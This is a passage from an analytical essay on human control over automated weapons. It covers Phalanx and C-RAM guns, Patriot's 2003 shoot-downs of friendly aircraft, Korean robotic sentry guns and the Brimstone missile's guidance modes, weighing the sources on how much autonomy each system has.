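The tests could not have helped in either case. The aircraft and the target were flying the same course at the same speed, about 175 metres a second, so if one fitted the profile, the other probably did too. The target's builders had used radar-reflecting material to make it easier to lock on to, but the gun could not distinguish which of two radar echoes came from the crewed aircraft.

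Whether a person could have told the aircraft from the target in time depends on the length of the tow cable, which officials disputed. American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, a gap of about 23 seconds at that speed. A Japanese official told Reuters that the cable was 100 metres long, which leaves little more than half a second. A crew in manual mode could have waited for the second contact if the cable was the longer one, but an operator looking at radar data would have had great difficulty with the shorter one. In that case, the only safe course would have been not to fire.

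The later Block 1B version of Phalanx added cameras, which TWZ describes as a useful visual means of telling friend from foe. On a clear afternoon, they would have shown an operator an aircraft. They help only if someone looks at the picture before the gun fires, and only manual mode requires this.

### USS Gravely, 2024

In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a missile that Houthi forces had fired at it in the Red Sea. The missile came within one nautical mile of the ship before the gun destroyed it, according to National Security Journal, which credits the crew with the engagement. The gun may still have fired in automatic mode, since people also credit the crew when it has switched the gun to automatic beforehand.

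At 300 metres a second, a missile covers a nautical mile in about six seconds. If the gun was in automatic, a supervisor had almost no time to stop a mistake. If it was in manual, somebody must have been at the panel and ready to fire. That is possible, because the ship's larger radar could have warned the crew well before the missile came within the gun's range. But the Stark's manning that evening, with nobody at the panel, would have been fatal here too.

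### Against rockets and mortars

In 2004 the US Army's chief of staff asked for a better way to protect troops in Iraq from mortar fire, and the Army responded by mounting a Phalanx on a trailer. The first two reached Iraq in May 2005. Soldiers call the whole system C-RAM, for "counter-rocket, artillery and mortar", and the gun is also called Centurion.

In addition to its own radar, the land gun relies on separate radars around the base to detect an incoming round. A command system then predicts the round's path, ranks it against any others, sets off sirens and lights so that people can take cover, and directs the gun toward it. A ship's gun fires solid metal rounds that fall into the sea, but the land gun fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves if they miss, because they would otherwise come down on the base or the town next to it.

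It is unclear whether a soldier must approve firing. NavWeaps writes that the C-RAM system itself "authorizes" the gun to open fire, which suggests that no person has to. Defense Industry Daily describes the process from detection to firing without mentioning human approval, although it says the Phalanx family in general can fire by itself or under manual command. Neither account rules out a soldier approving the shot. Both mainly describe the equipment, and neither sets out the Army's procedures.

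One good reason why a base might require a person to approve firing, where a ship would not, is that it may have more time. Without air resistance, a shell that lands *R* metres away after leaving the tube at an angle *θ* would spend √(2*R* tan *θ* / *g*) seconds in the air, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. For a mortar 3 km away, that gives about 25 seconds at 45 degrees and about 41 seconds at 70 degrees. The radars use some of that time, and the gun's bullets take 3.7 seconds to reach 2,000 metres. Even so, enough may remain for somebody to approve the shot.

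Friendly aircraft are another reason to require a human release on land. Helicopters and transports take off and land near a base's guns all day, and shooting one down could kill far more people than most mortar shells do. People on a base can also take shelter when the siren sounds, which a ship cannot do. These reasons make a human release on land plausible, but they don't show that the Army requires one.

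There is also little evidence of how well the land gun works. NavWeaps repeats reports that the first two guns shot down mortar rounds. But according to Defense Industry Daily, when Taiwan wanted to buy three systems to protect its airfields, the Pentagon told it that no evaluation test data existed. Taiwan dropped the plan in 2020.

### Other guns and a network that fires several weapons

General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems calls Phalanx the only close-in weapon in service that can search, evaluate, track, engage and assess a kill completely autonomously. Its main competitor, Goalkeeper, from the Dutch branch of Thales, can by most accounts also run from search to kill without an operator's help. The claim may be true only in the narrower sense that Phalanx performs all these functions in a self-contained unit. Goalkeeper has a heavier 30 mm gun, but installing it requires cutting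 into the deck, while Phalanx bolts on.

Russia's AK-630, a six-barrelled 30 mm gun, takes its aiming data from a radar mounted elsewhere on the ship, and an operator can also direct it with an optical sight. Its automatic and manual modes are broadly like those of Phalanx, but no source as good as the American inquiries shows how Russian crews use them.

The Americans have since given other weapons some of the same autonomy. SeaRAM keeps the Phalanx mount and electronics but replaces the gun with a launcher for 11 small missiles. The Ship Self-Defense System is a computer network for American ships without Aegis. *Close-In Weapon System Radar* describes it as combining detections from the ship's radars, its receivers for enemy signals and its IFF system into a single set of tracks. The system then ranks the threats and assigns weapons to them.

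This network has the same two modes as the gun. As a decision aid, it shows operators "recommend engage". In automatic mode, it can fire the ship's missiles and Phalanx guns, jam the attacker's radar, and launch chaff or a decoy, in whatever combination it calculates. Switching it to automatic hands over far more control than switching a Phalanx to automatic. But the network can use the IFF replies that the gun alone lacks, and it can coordinate the ship's guns with its own decoys. The chaff that drew the Jarrett's fire came from another ship, so such coordination would not by itself have protected the Missouri.

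## Patriot: automatic fire and the shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot, in service since 1984, is the US Army's main ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van from which two soldiers conduct engagements. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The inquiries that followed, and later work by an Army psychologist, give an unusually full public account of how soldiers supervise a weapon that can fire by itself.

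### Two modes and a borrowed program

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. The same programs evaluate the tracks in both modes. According to *Field Manual No. 44-85*, the Army's manual for Patriot units, they identify hostile and threatening tracks, rank them and show the operators the result. The operator can override any automatic decision to engage and can abort a missile in flight.

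That last detail comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a memoir by an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on the system for more than 35 years. An engineer at the main contractor once told Hawley that the rules for automatic mode were adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once somebody gave Safeguard permission to start, its computer ran the battle. That was reasonable for a nuclear war, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are easier to make.

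Hawley's early studies found the rules too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that they worked badly in unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode. Hawley mainly objects that the mode is mostly all-or-nothing. A Patriot operator has few points at which to influence what the computer does, whereas an Aegis captain can write the conditions for automatic fire into a doctrine statement.

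The Army changed its mind because of ballistic missiles. Without air resistance, a missile fired at the best angle to travel *R* metres would land at about √(*gR*) metres a second, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. For a range of 300 km, that is about 1,700 metres a second, fast enough to cover the last 50 km in roughly half a minute. A jet flying at 250 metres a second needs more than three minutes to cover the same distance. Hawley accepts that such engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step.

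The Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles from 1988, and crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Scientists later disputed how many Scuds the crews had hit. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but the Army came out of it confident in the automatic mode. In 1992 he warned against relying on that mode, but he says his warning had no effect.

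### What the computer tells the crew

Patriot's computer sorts tracks into classes that include aircraft, tactical ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles such as the HARM, which home on radars. It identifies missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. If a friendly jet's IFF transponder fails, only the flight profile can distinguish it from a missile. The crew sees the classification as a symbol on a screen.

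In 2003 the computer's classification also affected whether a battery was allowed to fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war. Batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles, and they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. A friendly jet was therefore in danger mainly if the system misclassified it as one of these two types of missile, which happened in each shoot-down.

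### Tornado ZG710, 23 March 2003

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, Tornado ZG710 was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at about 5,500 metres. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF and got no answer. They launched a missile, which killed both airmen aboard the Tornado instantly.

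The British Board of Inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were "very broad", because programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began to descend. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

IFF failed on both the Tornado and the Patriot battery. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but the Tornado's IFF set had probably suffered a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment.

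The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely alone, and lists it among the causes. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system was in "autonomous mode", which readers could easily mistake for automatic fire.

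The Board does not name the engagement mode, but it says that the crew launched the missile and had about a minute to decide whether to engage, which suggests semi-automatic mode. Hawley, however, attributes both shoot-downs to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, and his account of the weeks after the Tornado was shot down implies that batteries had been using it. Both accounts could be right if this battery had set automatic fire for ballistic missiles only, since the computer had classified the Tornado as something other than a ballistic missile. A person probably fired at the Tornado, but the public evidence is not conclusive.

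Sources also disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The Board's figure is a minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how the Army handled human factors in the system, puts it at under ten seconds. The two figures may measure from different moments. The Board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting was at least possible with a minute available, but with ten seconds it would have risked the lives of everyone at the battery. The Board's figure seems more reliable because the Board had witness statements from both countries and the aircraft's data recorder.

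### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shoot-down, commanders wanted another check before any missile was fired. According to Hawley, they kept the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby. Patriot could then track and select targets by itself but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying near Karbala in central Iraq, on their way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. US Central Command, which ran the war, released a summary of its investigation twenty months later. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded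 that the missile was heading for the battery itself. Each report made the other units more confident in the identification. Patriot missiles shot down the jet, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley explains the error differently. He writes that there was no missile and that electromagnetic interference with the radar created a false track. The PAC-3, the type of Patriot missile the battery fired, switches on its own seeker as it nears the expected target. The seeker detected the F/A-18 there instead of a ballistic missile. If he is right, agreement between the two batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because interference could have affected both radars.

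In Hawley's account, the tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know that this would happen or had forgotten it under pressure.

Press reports of Central Command's summary disagree about what was ordered. The Washington Post writes that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the centre ordered the battery into launch status and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures. An order to go to launch status fits Hawley's version well, and a journalist could easily have shortened it to an order to launch. Hawley's team had also read documents from the boards of inquiry, whose reports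 are classified. So moving the launchers from standby to ready was very probably enough for the system to fire, although the detailed evidence is one expert's account.

Standby prevented automatic fire, much as the red setting of the Aegis firing key does, but it protected friendly aircraft only as long as everyone giving orders understood what switching to "ready" would do.

Unlike on the night of the Tornado shoot-down, the batteries and the command centre could communicate, which helped the mistake to spread. The Washington Post's account does not mention the jet's IFF. If the track was false, a working transponder might not have helped much, since there was no aircraft where the radar was querying.

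An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thinks the board was unfair and judged with hindsight. A Central Command spokeswoman told reporters that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, then required the batteries to get specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. This kept a person in the loop, but Hawley points out that there is often no time to ask when a ballistic missile is incoming. No more ballistic missiles arrived in that war, so the rule was never tested against one.

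### A few enemy missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a "substantial success". Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and no missile caused damage or casualties.

Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With about 60 batteries deployed, there were millions of chances to confuse an aircraft with a missile. Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties, but American batteries made just eleven engagements in the war, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. The same error rate per sortie would have done far less harm in a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft flying.

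This is why the Board criticised how the Army operated Patriot. The procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Board wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also criticised the poor performance of Mode 4 IFF and the weak links between air-defence systems, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone".

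### Hawley on supervision

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He also wanted to know how the Army had reached a point where accidents like the 2003 shoot-downs were almost inevitable. Hawley's team reviewed the inquiry documents, interviewed people and watched crews train.

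Hawley found that the causes went back years. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody tested whether they could, and warnings about the problem did not reach the training courses. The Army taught crews to perform set drills quickly. Its own board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too deadly a weapon for crews with such limited training.

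Hawley argues that automation had also changed the operators' job from controlling engagements directly to mostly watching a machine do it. People are bad at staying alert for hours while nothing happens. They also lose track of the wider situation when they are not working on it, and they need that knowledge to see when the computer is wrong. More automation therefore calls for more expertise, but the Army had cut both training and experience after 1991. He describes an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew as "a de facto fully automated system", even though someone is at the controls.

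Hawley had warned of these problems beforehand, so he has some interest in an explanation that proves him right. But the British Board independently found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley thinks automatic fire is necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, and that a crew that trusts the machine too little could then be overwhelmed.

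### Was automation to blame?

The American investigation had a different emphasis. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports Central Command's findings that Patriot misidentified the Tornado because the aircraft's IFF failed, and that the Patriot crew had followed the procedures and rules of engagement. On this view, the remedy is working transponders and better training and procedures, and the automation is not the problem.

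This argument is strong for the Tornado. The British Board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. If a person did fire, removing automatic mode would not have prevented the shoot-down. Better aircraft routing might have helped more, because planners wrote the return-to-base procedures without considering where the Patriot batteries were.

Still, these failures are hard to separate from the automation. Programmers wrote the broad criteria into the computer, and the crew were trained to believe the result. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, which seems to fit the evidence better than a finding centred on the transponder.

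The argument is weaker for the F/A-18. Soldiers did break launch procedures, and better training might have taught the tactical director what his order would do. But in semi-automatic mode the same order would only have prepared the launchers, and somebody would have had to authorise the shot separately. Two batteries and a command centre already believed they were facing a missile, so that person might well have fired anyway, but the extra step would have given them a few more seconds and removed the chance of firing by accident.

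### What the Army changed

The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong and increased oversight of decisions to engage. Instructors now use cases like those of 2003 and teach operators to question how the system has classified a track. The Army also developed new software and tested a Fire Coordination Center at battalion level, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. If the test succeeded, the larger battalion team would take over the decision to fire from the two soldiers in the van.

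The results were mixed. Hawley reported that friendly shoot-downs and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent" during an operational test of the new software, and blamed much of this on poor crew preparation. In 2017, Hawley wrote that training was not substantially longer and that the Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar errors kept appearing in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

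## Korean sentry guns: autonomy restricted at the customers' request

Robotic sentry guns are designed to shoot people, whereas the automatic modes of Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot exist mainly to stop missiles. The guns are turrets that watch an area through cameras and can detect an intruder, follow him and, in some versions, fire. In 2017 SIPRI found only three models, the Israeli Sentry Tech and two from South Korea. Samsung Techwin completed its SGR-A1 in 2006 for the border with North Korea, and DODAAM completed the Super aEgis II, which is unrelated to the American ship system, in 2010. DODAAM has acknowledged that its gun could originally fire by itself, while Samsung has denied that the SGR-A1 could.

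### From a warm shape to a shot

The Super aEgis II usually carries a 12.7 mm machine gun. Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot* also lists a 40 mm grenade launcher and a portable anti-aircraft missile. The turret has a colour camera for daylight, a thermal camera for darkness and a laser that measures distance. It can supposedly detect and lock on to a person 3 km away by day and 2.2 km at night. It turns at 60 degrees a second, so it can face an intruder directly behind it in three seconds.

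If someone walks towards an air base that the gun is guarding, its cameras detect a shape, and software classifies it as a person from its heat and motion. The turret follows the person while the laser measures the range. The gun can then question the person through a speech interface and warn them to stop, although SIPRI does not explain what the gun does with the answer.

In human-in-the-loop mode, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun's ability to fire and then give a manual command to shoot. DODAAM also offers human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop modes, in which the gun needs no command to fire.

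The password stops unauthorised people from firing the gun, while the command to shoot puts a human in the loop. SIPRI does not specify whether the operator enters the password before every shot or once at the start of a watch. If the operator enters it only once per watch, the command is the only check on each attack.

### What the customers asked for

DODAAM originally designed the gun to carry out every step by itself, including firing. According to SIPRI, prospective buyers worried that it might make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added the three modes. DODAAM reported that all its current users had set the gun to keep a human in the loop.

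SIPRI takes this account from a July 2015 BBC article, so its wording is at best a paraphrase of what DODAAM told a journalist. SIPRI cites no customer who confirms it, and the company had an interest in reassuring the public. The account is still plausible, because the reported foreign buyers, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, use the gun to protect air bases and some critical infrastructure, where guards, mechanics and delivery drivers move around all day. A gun that fired at any human shape could easily kill one of them.

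The order of events may have been more complicated, though. A 2007 profile of DODAAM in a Korean aerospace trade magazine, *선조들의 얼을 첨단 기술에 담는다*, describes an earlier gun called the aEgis, which carried a rifle or machine gun. It fired automatically when a suspicious object appeared, but to prevent accidental shots it also had a semi-automatic setting in which it fired only when a central control room directed it to. Users could also restrict the gun to a set area.

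So DODAAM already offered a way to keep a person in charge of firing three years before it finished the Super aEgis II. New Atlas' *DoDAMM's Super aEgis 2*, an early report on the newer gun, lists a manual mode as well as the fully autonomous one. The customers may therefore have asked DODAAM to add stronger safeguards, such as the password, rather than to introduce manual control.

DODAAM probably restricted automatic fire without removing it. SIPRI lists the two automatic modes as part of the revised gun, and Army Guide lists "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety" as a feature. SIPRI also writes that users "configured" their guns to keep a human in the loop, which suggests they could change the setting back. That word is weak evidence, however, because it was relayed by a journalist and a research institute. DODAAM may have delivered some guns without the automatic software, or it may control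 the code that unlocks that software.

### The argument over the SGR-A1

In *The South Korean Sentry*, Velez-Green (2015) collected contradictory statements about whether the SGR-A1 could fire by itself. He favours such weapons for defending borders, and he thinks reliable reports show that this one can work with a human on the loop. He cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, several news organisations and a report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research. None of them built the gun, and Velez-Green does not explain how they got their information.

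Velez-Green also quotes Myung Ho Yoo, the leader of Samsung's team, who said in 2007 that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes "should" to imply that the robot could make the decision. This is weak evidence, because an engineer might have used the same words to explain a gun that always needed a person to make that decision.

Samsung publicly denied that the guns could fire without a human. In 2007 Popular Science reported that the company insisted a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Velez-Green quotes both statements but thinks neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to an automatic mode, given the bad press about killer robots on the border.

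There is fair reason to discount a spokesman's denial, but less reason to discount advertising. Samsung Techwin's *SGR series*, a primary source, is a brochure for the version sold as the SGR-1. The gun can select and track targets automatically, but the brochure calls it remotely operated and describes an operator using it against intruders while a "strike team" is on its way. It mentions no automatic firing mode. Other Samsung sales literature, quoted in IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin's latest*, calls the SGR-1 a "remote controlled system". If the gun could fire by itself, one might expect Samsung to have advertised the fact, as DODAAM did in the published specification of its gun. But Samsung was also offering the SGR-1 to airports, power plants and historic sites, and it could have left out a function that the army's version had.

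Even Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, describes the gun as a "precursor" to a fully autonomous weapon and says it can fire if a human gives the command. Army Technology, citing the South Korean news agency Yonhap on an army trial, also describes an operator ordering the gun to fire. SIPRI concludes that the SGR-A1 could only alert an operator, who then took control. It reports that each robot needed at least two people, an operator and a commander.

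The SGR-A1 probably kept a human in the loop, both as Samsung sold it and as the army tested it, though an early version may have had an automatic mode. Even if no version did, the computer already picked out and followed targets, and the gun already accepted a remote command to fire. To add an automatic mode, a programmer might only have had to let the computer send that command, unless the key that Samsung described physically blocked it.

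### Why an empty zone makes automatic fire easy

The demilitarised zone (DMZ) is the strip of land that separates the two Koreas. Velez-Green writes that Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to identify any human in it as an enemy. This makes the target profile much simpler, because the software does not have to tell soldiers from farmers. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) describes pattern-recognition software that distinguishes people from animals and other objects.

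The gun's fixed position also helps. The background in its cameras changes little, so a moving person stands out, and the army can survey the ground in advance. People are also easy to follow. Someone 800 metres away who runs across the gun's view at 4 metres a second moves through about 0.3 degrees (4/800 of a radian) each second. The Super aEgis II can turn about 200 times as fast.

But a slow target also weakens the case for automatic fire. Velez-Green reports that the SGR-A1 can detect people two miles away by day and one mile away at night, and that its machine gun has a range of 800 metres. A person running straight towards it at 4 metres a second would take about ten minutes to come within the gun's range after being detected by day, and more than three minutes at night. Hills and trees could shorten these times considerably, but a Phalanx crew has only seconds to respond to a missile.

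Velez-Green's argument for automatic fire therefore depends on harder situations that could arise in a battle. Several groups might attack different points at once while one operator is watching several guns, or a sniper might escape in the time it takes to get approval. On an ordinary night, with one person approaching the fence, an operator would usually have time to look at the picture and issue a warning.

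### Surrender and civilians

According to SIPRI, sentry guns that work mainly from heat and motion cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Velez-Green accepts this and wants automatic guns only where civilians do not go. He considers the DMZ such a place and points out that most North Korean refugees go around it through China. Some may still cross the zone, however, and they would fit the same heat and motion profile as raiders.

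DODAAM was reportedly working on software to tell friend from foe by uniform. This might protect South Korean patrols, but it would not help a civilian, who has no uniform, or a defecting soldier, who is wearing the enemy's. SIPRI also repeats a claim that the Super aEgis II can sense explosives under a person's outer clothing. Even if it can, finding no explosives would not rule out that the person is a soldier or show what he intends to do.

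SIPRI and Velez-Green report that the SGR-A1 can recognise surrender motions, such as raised arms, but neither gives test results. Human Rights Watch published a photograph of the robot in a test with a surrendering soldier, but the caption omits the robot's response. At most, the software recognises a posture. A wounded soldier trying to surrender may be unable to raise his arms, and another may lie face down or wave a shirt instead. Someone with raised arms may only be pushing through branches.

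Distance makes this harder. A thermal camera with 640 pixels across a five-degree view would cover a width of about 190 metres at 2.2 km. Each pixel would span 30 cm, and a standing person would be about six pixels tall and two wide. That may be enough to detect something warm and moving, but it doesn't show the position of the arms. At 800 metres the person would be about 16 pixels tall, and raised arms might be visible. A longer lens would show more detail, but over a narrower area.

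A human operator sees the same picture no more clearly, but can respond to the uncertainty. The SGR-A1's operator could speak to the person through the gun's audio equipment, watch the reaction and decide not to fire. The supervisor of an automatic gun has less chance to do this, and Velez-Green concedes that the supervisor could probably disable the gun only after it had shot the first innocent person.

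Lawyers disagree about whether an army could lawfully use such a gun in fully autonomous mode. SIPRI describes one view that this would always be unlawful, because the gun cannot distinguish civilians or judge whether the harm is proportionate. On another view, it could be lawful in a place like the DMZ, if it is reasonable to assume that no civilians are present and the circumstances make the use of force proportionate. But those conditions do not account for enemy soldiers who surrender, and the law of war forbids attacking them once they have clearly done so.

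### Where the guns have been deployed

SIPRI writes that neither Korean gun has ever been fielded in the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons there. The armistice alone does not prove this, and Velez-Green cites reports that the SGR-A1 was first tested in the DMZ in 2010 and that several units were operational by 2015. Army Technology places the trial at a guard post on the southern side of the buffer zone. The sources may disagree partly because they describe the location loosely, since a gun just outside the zone could still watch and fire into it.

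SIPRI also reports that the South Korean army deployed the SGR-A1 experimentally in Afghanistan and Iraq, and it lists the gun as retired by 2017. The 2007 profile of DODAAM claims that the aEgis served in Iraq. Both guns may have gone there, or the press may have confused them.

An early Army Technology article could not confirm that the Super aEgis II had been deployed on the border. StrategyPage (2020) later reported that the South Korean army had bought most of the guns for use on the DMZ. It says they are usually mounted in concrete towers and that each remote operator controls several. The army may have bought them after SIPRI's study, but StrategyPage is a weak source on this gun. It says the gun was introduced in 2015, although DODAAM had finished developing it five years earlier.

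StrategyPage also reports that South Korean troops tried to use a remotely controlled 12.7 mm machine gun during an exchange of fire with North Korea, but a "system problem" prevented it from working. StrategyPage appears to identify the weapon as a Super aEgis II. It does not explain the fault, but an operator in a distant bunker depends on a console, a data link and the turret's motors, and a failure in any of them can stop the gun from firing. The StrategyPage report dates from June 2020 and SIPRI's from 2017, so neither shows whether the army has since replaced these guns or changed their settings.

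## Brimstone: a missile that can search for vehicles or follow a laser

Brimstone is a British missile that the Royal Air Force (RAF) fires from jets, mostly at vehicles. It weighs about 50 kg and entered service in 2005. A crew can guide it to a vehicle with a laser, or send it to an area where it searches for vehicles with its own radar. As with the Super aEgis II, the autonomous version came first, and closer human control followed at the users' request. Brimstone's early combat record is easier to check than the sentry gun's, because the British government has stated how crews guided the missile.

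### Three modes on one data sheet

*Brimstone* (2023), a data sheet from the missile's maker, MBDA, lists three modes. The first is laser guidance alone, which MBDA recommends for stationary targets that reflect little radar.

The second mode adds radar, for fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings where it is hard to keep a laser spot on the target. Andy Allen, who sells the missile for MBDA, says in DPI's *Fire and Brimstone* that the radar takes over from the laser as the missile gets close. In a 2013 test, the Brimstone 2 version used the laser to pick up a target moving at 113 km/h and then switched to radar, according to CSIS, an American think tank.

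The third mode is fire-and-forget and uses radar alone. Several missiles can attack different targets at once. A crew can use radar guidance against a vehicle it has already found or against an area, so the table lists these uses separately.

| Guidance | Who chooses the vehicle | When the choice becomes final | Can the crew divert the missile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | Whoever aims the laser | Just before impact | Yes, by moving the laser spot |
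| Laser, then radar | Whoever aims the laser | Probably when the radar takes over | Until then |
| Radar, at a vehicle already found | The crew | At launch | No |
| Radar, over an area | The missile, within limits set by the crew | When the radar finds a match | No |

Even with a laser, the crew can divert the missile only while it still has room to turn. DPI and CSIS don't say at what distance the radar takes over in the second mode, or whether moving the laser after that would still divert the missile.

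The "no" for radar guidance is based on the lack of a radio link. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by an RAF squadron's weapons leader, listed a data link only among future improvements. MBDA's 2023 data sheet doesn't mention one.

### From the search box to the self-destruct point

Suppose scouts report enemy tanks behind a ridge 10 km from a British jet. The crew can't see them, but it can give the missile a place to look. Mulholland lists the data that the missile needs before launch:

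- the target's latitude, longitude and altitude
- the distance at which to start searching
- the distance at which to stop
- the distance at which to self-destruct
- the attack mode, which determines how several missiles share the targets

He marked manual entry of these data as a future feature, so crews in 2006 presumably took them from the aircraft's systems or a prepared plan. Think Defence, a British website on military equipment, writes that the target area can come from outside the aircraft or be entered directly by the crew.

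After launch, the missile climbs or descends to its cruising height and flies towards the area on autopilot. It does not search on the way, so it can pass safely over friendly troops. At the start-search point, its radar begins to scan the ground.

The radar works at 94 GHz, a wavelength of about 3 mm, which is short enough to show some of a vehicle's shape. Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* gives the beam width as one degree, so at 1 km the beam covers a patch about 17 metres across. The radar covers a strip of ground across the missile's path, and this strip moves forwards as the missile flies.

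The missile's computer compares each radar return with the vehicle signatures in its memory. Marsh (2014), in *Defining the Scope of Autonomy*, quotes an RAF description in which the missile rejects returns from cars, buses and buildings and keeps searching until it finds a valid target. The crew can restrict the missile to targets inside a designated box. Once a return matches, the missile tracks that vehicle and picks a point on it to hit.

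At its top speed of Mach 1.8, or about 600 metres a second, Brimstone would cross a search area 2 km long in little more than three seconds, and at half that speed in less than seven. Even with a radio link, a person would therefore have very little time to approve the target, although the crew might be able to call the missile off earlier in the flight.

If the missile finds no matching target before the stop-search point, it stops accepting targets and then destroys itself at the preset distance. This protects people and objects beyond the search area but not those inside it.

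### How a salvo shares its targets

Each launcher holds three missiles, and a jet's full load is twelve, according to Mulholland. If all twelve attacked the first tank they found, the crew would waste most of them. The attack modes reduce this risk with rules that the crew selects before launch.

In a point attack, all the missiles search the same area. In a column attack, three or six missiles each target a different vehicle along the column, according to their order of release. In an area attack, three to twelve missiles each calculate a search area from the target position, the launcher's number and the missile's place in the release order.

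The missiles need no contact with one another, because all of that information is available at launch. Without contact, however, they can't correct one another's mistakes. If the second missile in a column attack was meant to hit the second tank but failed to detect the first, it would count the third tank as the second and attack the third missile's target.

Mulholland reports that 21 of 22 missiles hit in the RAF's 2005 trials, which covered every attack mode and both stationary and moving targets. The result is good evidence that the recognition and steering work on a test range, but weaker evidence of how the missile would behave among similar vehicles that it should not attack.

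A later trial at sea came closer to testing this. MBDA reported, in a statement quoted by Think Defence, that a radar-guided salvo destroyed three small boats inside a "kill box" without damaging neutral vessels nearby. The wording suggests that the neutral vessels were outside the box. If so, the boundary may have protected them, and the trial shows little about whether the radar could distinguish them from the targets.

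### When the crew has already found the vehicle

In what the RAF calls direct mode, the pilot selects a target with the aircraft's sighting system before release, but the missile may still have to find that vehicle with its own radar after launch. A single tank in an open field gives the radar nothing else to match, but if the pilot chose one tank in a line of similar ones, the missile might hit the tank next to it.

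In indirect mode, the aircraft's crew cannot see the target, but a soldier or drone operator might have picked out a particular tank and sent its position to the jet. The crew could then draw a small search area around that position. The terms "direct" and "indirect" describe only what the crew can see, so an indirect attack isn't necessarily autonomous.

### The laser came second

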